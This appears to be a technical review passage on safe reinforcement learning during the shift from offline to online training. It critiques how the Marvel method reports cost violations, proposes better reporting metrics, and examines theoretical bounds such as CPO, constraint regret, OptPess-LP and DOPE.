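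Suppose the cost was 100 in each of those 60 episodes and then settled at 19.2. The excess cost would be $60\times80=4{,}800$, and both of Marvel's entries in the table could still be the same. At the maximum cost of 200 per episode, the excess would be 10,800. Nothing suggests that the real figure was so high, but it is consistent with the table.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge an early spike in cost, but their learning curves don't show it because they leave out step 0, the offline policy's own performance. If cost jumps from 11 to 100 at the first update, a curve that starts after that update begins at its highest point and slopes downwards, so a failed transition looks like steady progress. Readers have to take the starting cost from the table and add it to the curve themselves.

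Averaging over seeds can also make a spike look smaller. If four runs have a cost of 8 and the fifth has a cost of 68, the average is 20. Five runs may also include no spike at all. If each run has a one-in-five chance of a serious spike, the chance that none of the five has one is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

In the main text, Chen and colleagues write that Marvel's cost stays below the limit in all environments. In CarRun after BEAR-lag, its cost was below the limit at the end of training but averaged 60.0 at the first checkpoint. The average excess over the limit was therefore at least 40 per episode, and 300 episodes had passed by then, so this was more than a momentary spike. The warm start's cost was lower at that checkpoint, at 38.1, but it had risen to 50.1 by the end of training, still above the limit.

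A smaller exception comes from a BallCircle test with a better offline policy, whose return was 446 and whose cost was 6. Marvel's two entries for this test, apparently from the same two checkpoints, have costs of 20.5 and 20.9. Chen and colleagues call the violation minor, which it is, and say that a few updates can correct it. But if the entries are 400 updates apart, further training didn't correct it.

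Many episodes can also exceed the limit even when the average cost is just inside it. If Marvel's episode costs followed a normal distribution with an average of 19.8 and a standard deviation of 5, Marvel would satisfy the average constraint it is designed for, but about 48% of its episodes would break a per-episode limit of 20.

### Which multiplier rule, and how many episodes

Chen and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the warm start used the adaptive controller, which affects how to read the benchmark. The appendix says it did not, and other parts of the paper support this. One experiment compares the warm start with a version that has a well-chosen initial multiplier, and the paper describes both as using dual ascent. The ablation study also treats "controller without re-fitted critics" as a separate method from plain fine-tuning, which would make no sense if plain fine-tuning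 already had the controller.

The warm start therefore probably used dual ascent from zero. This matters little for the stagnation on BallCircle, because adding the controller alone gave much the same result. But slow dual ascent could explain part of the persistent cost of about 100 after BEAR-lag, in which case the difference between Marvel and the warm start would combine the effects of the critics and the controller.

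The amount of live experience is also reported inconsistently. An appendix gives 120,000 interactions for BallCircle, at 600 per update. That makes 200 updates, but the main table continues to 500, which would need 300,000 interactions. Chen and colleagues cite 1.5 million for a standard implementation, which is 12.5 times the lower figure and 5 times the higher one. Perhaps the lower figure refers to the point at which Marvel had converged.

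The paper's pseudocode gives yet another schedule, in which several updates follow each episode. Then 20 updates would take at most 20 episodes instead of 60, and a cost of 100 in every episode would produce an excess of at most 1,600 instead of 4,800. Readers can't convert the learning curves into an amount of harm without a firm number of episodes per update.

### What the cumulative-cost plot adds

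The best evidence that Marvel's early cost was justified is an appendix plot of the highest return reached so far against the total cost of all live interactions, including the early episodes. Chen and colleagues report that Marvel reached the highest return for any given cumulative cost. A method that learned quickly but had a huge initial spike in cost would do badly on this plot, so the result weighs against the worst cases above.

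But cumulative cost counts every unit equally, whether it falls below or above the limit. With a limit of 20, ten episodes at a cost of 108 and 60 episodes at a cost of 18 both move a method 1,080 units to the right, although the first sequence exceeds the limit by a total of 880 and the second never exceeds it. A method that uses its full allowance without exceeding it also moves further right than one that stays at zero cost and learns nothing.

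The vertical axis has a different weakness, because it shows the highest return so far even if the policy that achieved it exceeded the cost limit. Training from scratch on BallRun had a return of 1,055.9 and a cost of 75.4 at the first checkpoint. The axis would show at least that return for the rest of training, although the final return within the limit was only 315.2. Because the maximum never falls, the axis also would not show the drop in Marvel's return on BallCircle after BEAR-lag, from 621.1 to 552.3.

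The plot would measure the transition if its horizontal axis showed cumulative excess cost and its vertical axis showed the highest return among policies whose average cost was within the limit at the time.

### What the transition studies report

Other studies use such different measures that their results can't be combined. The table includes GOLD, in which Li and colleagues use an offline policy as a guide, and RLPD-GX, in which Cai and colleagues enforce a given rule.

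| Method | Measures of violation | What these measures cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Marvel | Average cost at 20% and 100% of training, cost curves, cumulative-cost plot | Total excess cost, worst episode, share of episodes over the limit |
| GOLD | Final average cost with its spread, cost curves for two tasks | Any excess, since the paper gives no cost limit |
| FARL | Total failed episodes in simulation, failing state-action pairs on the robot | Whether the failures came early or late |
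| FOSP | Average cost before live training and at several checkpoints, collision rates on the robot | Cost before and between the checkpoints |
| RLPD-GX | Time to the first violation, early rate of proposed forbidden actions | Number and size of later violations |

FARL's count of failed episodes is the closest to a share of episodes over the limit, because its limit is effectively zero and every failed episode exceeds it. However, the count covers the task policy and the recovery policy together. FOSP has the earliest checkpoint, at 20,000 steps, which is about 20 episodes if its episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym. That was early enough to show the rise in cost on PointGoal1 from 1.45 to 3.40. A first checkpoint after 300 episodes would have missed the rise, because cost had fallen to 0.33 by 100,000 steps.

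### A report that would expose a spike

A study of the transition could make an early spike visible with little additional work, since algorithms such as Marvel already record the cost of every episode to set the multiplier. A minimal report would contain:

1. The offline policy's average cost before the first update, with its spread over many episodes, as step 0 of every curve.
2. The unsmoothed cost of each live episode in each run, at least until cost has settled under the limit.
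3. Total excess cost, peak cost and the share of episodes over the limit for the first 10, 60 and 300 live episodes and for the whole run. Each figure needs both the average over runs and the worst run.
4. The number of episodes before cost settled, with the rule for deciding this. One possible rule is that every later average of ten consecutive episodes stays within the limit.
5. The number of episodes and steps per update, and whether each cost comes from live training or from separate tests.

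The windows in the third item should be a number of episodes, not a percentage of training, because 20% of Marvel's training is 300 episodes on BallCircle but 2,400 on HalfCheetah. For run B, the first window alone would give an excess of 880, a peak of 108 and a 100% share over the limit.

Costs in live training and in tests can differ because a policy usually explores at random during training, while tests often use its most likely action. The difference is larger when a guide or recovery policy takes some of the actions. Studies that replace unsafe actions should therefore also report how often they did so, and how often the task policy still proposes unsafe actions at the end of training.

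The offline policy's excess cost is a useful baseline. On CarRun, the CPQ policy averaged 72, so running it unchanged for 300 episodes would have produced an excess of at least $300\times52=15{,}600$. If Marvel's total over the same episodes was lower, live training reduced violations overall, even if cost rose briefly at the start. On BallCircle, the offline policy averaged 11, so the baseline would probably be close to zero and almost any excess cost would come from live training.

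## What can be proved about violations during learning

Excess cost can be measured only after it occurs, but a theorem could bound it before the first live episode. Existing theorems cover the error of re-fitted critics, the cost after one policy update, and the total violations over a run. Given a policy already known to be safe, some even guarantee that every policy stays within the limit. Their conditions are hard to meet after offline training.

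### The error of Marvel's re-fitted critics

Marvel re-fits both critics to the frozen offline policy $\pi_0$ before live training. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains after $K$ rounds. For the cost critic, it holds with high probability that

$$\lVert Q_{c,K}-\hat Q_c^{\pi_0}\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{C\,\tilde\epsilon_c}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K\,\lVert Q_{c,0}-\hat Q_c^{\pi_0}\rVert.$$

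Here $Q_{c,0}$ is the critic from offline training and $\hat Q_c^{\pi_0}$ is the exact solution that re-fitting is meant to find. The double bars denote the root-mean-square error over states and actions, weighted by how often $\pi_0$ visits them.

The $\gamma^K$ term is the remaining error from the offline critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round reduces this error by 1%, so it takes 459 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size.

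More rounds do not shrink the fraction, because it comes from errors in the re-fitting. The approximation error $\tilde\epsilon_c$ is the mean squared error of one round. The coverage constant $C$ means that $\pi_0$ visits no combination of state and action more than $C$ times as often as the log does. With $C=4$ and $\tilde\epsilon_c=0.01$, a single round may be off by 0.2 on the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up these errors over the future and gives 20, as large as the cost limit. This comparison understates the error, because the critic predicts discounted cost while the limit applies to undiscounted cost. Twenty steps outside the BallCircle zone, spread evenly over an episode, have a discounted cost of only 8.7.

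An approximation error of 0.01 is also harder to reach than the theorem suggests. Leaving aside the small entropy term and assuming that the critic network can represent every target exactly, the stated formula is

$$\tilde\epsilon_c=\frac{22\,\log(|\mathcal F|/0.05)}{|D|}$$

at 95% confidence, where $|D|$ is the number of logged steps and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of critics that training can choose from. The proof, however, arrives at this expression multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a factor of 10,000 that the stated formula leaves out. The BallCircle log has 177,200 steps. With only 1,100 possible critics and $C=4$, the fraction is about 7 without the missing factor and about 705 with it. A discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1, so the corrected bound says nothing here. A neural network can represent far more than 1,100 critics, which makes the bound larger still.

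Even a tight bound would apply only to $\pi_0$. The first live update changes which actions the policy takes and the future costs that the critic should predict. Suppose the root-mean-square error under $\pi_0$ is 1 and comes entirely from actions that make up 1% of its visits. The error on those actions is then 10. If the update raises their share to half, the root-mean-square error rises to about 7, even if the critic doesn't change. The update is likely to favor those actions when the critic underestimates their cost. The theorem also doesn't involve the cost limit or the multiplier, so it can't bound the cost of a live episode.

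### Bounding the cost after one update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bounds the cost of the next policy directly. Its algorithm, CPO, searches for the update with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. CPO measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies and may not exceed $\delta$.

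Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. Then

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\kappa+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $J_c$ is the discounted cost. The excess arises because CPO predicts the new policy's cost in states that the old policy visited, while the new policy will reach others. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up cost over the episode, and the other reflects that a changed action can alter every later state.

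With $\gamma=0.99$, a typical $\delta$ of 0.01, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ (a tenth of the cost of one step outside the zone), the bound allows the next policy to exceed the limit by 140, although the discounted cost can't be higher than 100. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 reduces the allowed excess to 1.3 and the maximum cost to 10, so the bound can be useful for short horizons. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 at $\gamma=0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$ would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller.

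Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps every policy within the limit by adding a safety margin to the predicted cost. The margin grows so steeply with distance from the old policy that the steps would be too small in practice. CPO therefore leaves it out and has only the weaker bound.

Two more of the bound's assumptions become important after offline training. The first is that CPO uses the true effect of each action on cost. If the critic underestimates cost, CPO can accept an update that would fail the constraint under correct estimates. The second is that some policy within distance $\delta$ of the current one meets the predicted limit. There may have been no such policy within that distance of the CarRun policy that began live training at a cost of 72.

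*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this approach to problems where the objective is average reward per step instead of a discounted total, and proves a bound on the worst-case violation per update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same trust-region update.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Other theorems bound the violation over a whole run of $K$ episodes, which the literature calls constraint regret. There are two versions:

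$$R_{\text{weak}}=\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-\kappa\bigr),\qquad R_{\text{strong}}=\sum_{k=1}^K\max\bigl(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-\kappa\bigr).$$

Weak regret lets policies with expected costs below the limit offset those above it, while strong regret counts only the amounts above the limit. The table applies both measures, with a limit of 20, to runs A and B from the previous section, treating their costs as expected costs, and to a run of 100 policies whose expected costs alternate between 40 and 0.

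| Expected costs | Weak regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| Run A: 18 throughout | −200 | 0 |
| Run B: 108 for ten policies, then 8 for ninety | −200 | 880 |
| 40 and 0 in turn | 0 | 1,000 |

Weak regret lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so a bound on it doesn't show whether violations were steady or spiked in the first ten episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have zero weak regret while every second episode is unsafe. Until recently, the guarantees for algorithms that alternate between policy and multiplier updates covered only weak regret.

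The algorithms have this weakness as well as the proofs, because the multiplier in dual ascent can keep oscillating around its target. In the first section's example, where about one episode in ten had a cost of 100, weak regret would stay near zero over 1,500 episodes while strong regret would grow to about 12,000.

Müller and colleagues dampen these swings by adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a small leak to the multiplier:

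$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\bigl[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-\kappa)\bigr].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ sets the strength of the leak. The multiplier stays constant only when $J_c-\kappa=\tau\lambda$, so if it settles at a positive value, the cost is slightly over the limit. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this excess but also weakens the damping, which is one reason the guarantee improves so slowly.

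With high probability, the strong regret after $K$ episodes is at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$. The average excess per episode therefore tends to zero, and so does the share of episodes whose policy exceeds the limit by more than any fixed positive amount. For example, if the strong regret is 880, at most 88 policies can exceed the limit by 10 or more.

But the bound on average excess shrinks extremely slowly because the exponent is 13/14 before rounding. Halving the bound takes $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as many episodes. The constant also grows with the number of states, actions and steps. If the constant were 1,000, the bound would take about 27 billion episodes to fall below BallCircle's maximum excess of 180 per episode.

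The method does better than this in simulations. With five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the damped version settled. A larger learning rate made the ordinary algorithm oscillate faster but did not make the swings smaller. Müller and colleagues chose the damped version's settings by experiment, because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the settings from the proof.

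Even a strong-regret bound does not determine when violations occur. In run B, all 880 units of excess fall in the first ten episodes, which is when a bad transition from logged data to live training would cause them.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Müller and colleagues note that, without other information, an algorithm can learn that an unknown action is unsafe only by trying it. In several theorems, this information is a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses such a policy for an initial phase, which therefore adds no constraint regret. Violations during the exploration that follows count towards the bound.

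Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, go further and keep every policy within the limit with high probability. (This is not the team behind the DSRL benchmark.) Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, receives a baseline policy $\pi_b$ and its expected cost $\kappa_b<\kappa$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode, and uses the records to estimate rewards, costs and transitions.
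2. It adds an uncertainty margin to every estimated cost and every estimated reward. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the count, so unfamiliar actions look both costly and rewarding.
3. While the baseline's cost with these margins is at least $(\kappa+\kappa_b)/2$, it runs the baseline.
4. After that, it runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose cost, margins included, is within the limit.

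Exploration can widen over time because a policy close to the baseline uses little of the room under the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, the baseline's cost with margins is 12, and an unfamiliar policy's is 200. The algorithm can mix the two as long as the average cost stays at or below 20, which allows the unfamiliar policy in $8/188$ of the episodes, or about one in 23. Those episodes add to the counts and shrink the margins. Once the unfamiliar policy's cost with margins has dropped to 50, its share can rise to 21%, and at 20 the algorithm can use it in every episode.

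"Zero violation" therefore refers only to expected cost. In this example, one episode in 23 might still cost 200.

Given only that a safe policy exists and what its constraint value is, Liu and colleagues' method can still keep the summed violation below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in this sum, and they acknowledge that the method violates the constraint in its initial episodes, which matter most when moving from logged data to live training.

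### DOPE and the limits of counting

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP is so conservative in practice that it keeps choosing the baseline for very long periods. Their own algorithm has the same cost margins but a second source of optimism. Besides adding a bonus to rewards, it plans with the most favourable transition model that fits the data.

Planning with a favourable model could make a dangerous policy look safe. The cost margins prevent this because they are at least as large as the rise in cost from replacing the favourable model with the true one. A policy that meets the limit in the favourable model with the margins included therefore also meets it in the true model, as long as the true model is among those that fit the data.

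Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on three simulated problems, averaging results over 20 runs. One problem has three states in a circle, and another models a media buffer that holds up to 20 packets. In these two, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the expected-cost constraint in any episode, while an algorithm without cost margins violated it often. DOPE also stopped using the baseline much sooner than OptPess-LP did. A less conservative baseline improved DOPE's results only moderately.

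Both algorithms depend on counting, which requires a finite list of states and actions. The number of episodes for which DOPE must first run the baseline is of the order

$$\frac{S^2A\,H^4}{(\kappa-\kappa_b)^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the episode length. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For the three-state problem, with two actions, six steps, a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6, it comes to 4,050. For the media buffer it is about 550,000.

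BallCircle has continuous states, so the algorithm would never see exactly the same state twice. A coarse grid with ten values for each coordinate of position and velocity has 10,000 cells. With nine possible actions, 200 steps, a cost limit of 20 and a baseline cost of 11, the formula gives about $2\times10^{16}$ episodes, compared with 1,500 in Marvel's live training. Starting from the BEAR-lag policy's cost of 19 would reduce the gap below the limit from 9 to 1 and multiply the figure by 81.

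The practical methods use neural networks because a network can generalise from one state to similar ones, but it has no counts from which to calculate valid margins. Bura and colleagues list the restriction to finite problems as a limitation and leave function approximation for future work.

### Whether logged data can certify a baseline

An offline policy is an obvious candidate for the baseline, but the theorems require proof that its expected cost is below the limit. The most direct evidence would be episodes from that same policy. If episode costs lie between 0 and 200, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed for the true mean to be at most 5 above the observed mean, with 95% confidence:

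$$n=\frac{200^2\,\ln 20}{2\cdot5^2}\approx2{,}400.$$

An observed mean of 11 would then certify that the true mean is at most 16. Certifying only that the true mean is below 20 would take 740 episodes with an observed mean of 11, but about 60,000 with an observed mean of 19. If someone used the same episodes to pick the safest-looking of 100 policies and to certify it, the 2,400 episodes needed for the first result would rise to about 6,100, because one of the 100 might look safe by luck.

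Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that the range of costs permits. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance, and would need only about 400 episodes instead of 2,400 if the standard deviation were 5. The log contains none of these episodes, because they must come from the policy that was trained on it.

Liu and colleagues suggest running a baseline policy of unknown cost until the cost estimate is precise enough. This works if the policy is already known to be safe and only its exact cost is unknown. If its safety is uncertain, the live test episodes could themselves be unsafe. The paper's error margin also seems too narrow. It shrinks as episodes get longer, although the total cost of a longer episode can vary more. For 200-step episodes, the margin would need to be about 2,000 times as wide to match Hoeffding's inequality.

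Data from other policies can replace live episodes only after a correction. Importance weighting multiplies the cost of each logged trajectory by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{200}\frac{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced it. Trajectories that $\pi_0$ would produce more often than $\mu$ thus count for more. Small differences multiply over an episode. If $\pi_0$ is up to 5% more likely to choose each action, a weight can reach $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The range of the weighted costs grows by the same factor and the number of episodes by its square, so Hoeffding's inequality would require about 700 billion instead of 2,400.

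This worst case is pessimistic, and methods that reweight individual states instead of whole trajectories can reduce the problem. But they all need the log to cover what $\pi_0$ does. If $\pi_0$ takes an action that the log never contains, reweighting cannot supply the missing outcome. The methods also require knowing or estimating the logging policy's probabilities, which is difficult for DSRL logs because they pool trajectories from many policies.

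Marvel's theorem gives a guarantee based on a cost critic, which avoids the product of ratios. In the favourable example, its error bound of 20 is too wide to show that a cost of 11 is below a limit of 20. The coverage constant is also unknown in practice, because calculating it requires the states that $\pi_0$ would visit in live episodes. The guarantee for RLPD-GX, which learns from logged and live data together, assumes that the safety rule is correct.

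It is more realistic to certify the controller that produced the log than the newly trained policy. If a factory robot has run the same controller for 2,400 recorded episodes, with a mean cost of 11 and a maximum possible cost of 200, the controller has a certified mean cost of at most 16. It could then serve as the baseline. Even if the new policy cost 200 every time, running it in one of every 46 episodes would keep the expected cost at or below 20.

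Collecting the first 100 episodes with the new policy would then take about 4,600 live episodes in total. If those 100 also averaged a cost of 11, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the new policy's mean cost at about 36, and its share of episodes could rise to roughly 20%. (A strict version would widen the margins to allow for repeated checks.) This only works while the new policy stays fixed, because every update creates a policy with no episodes of its own.
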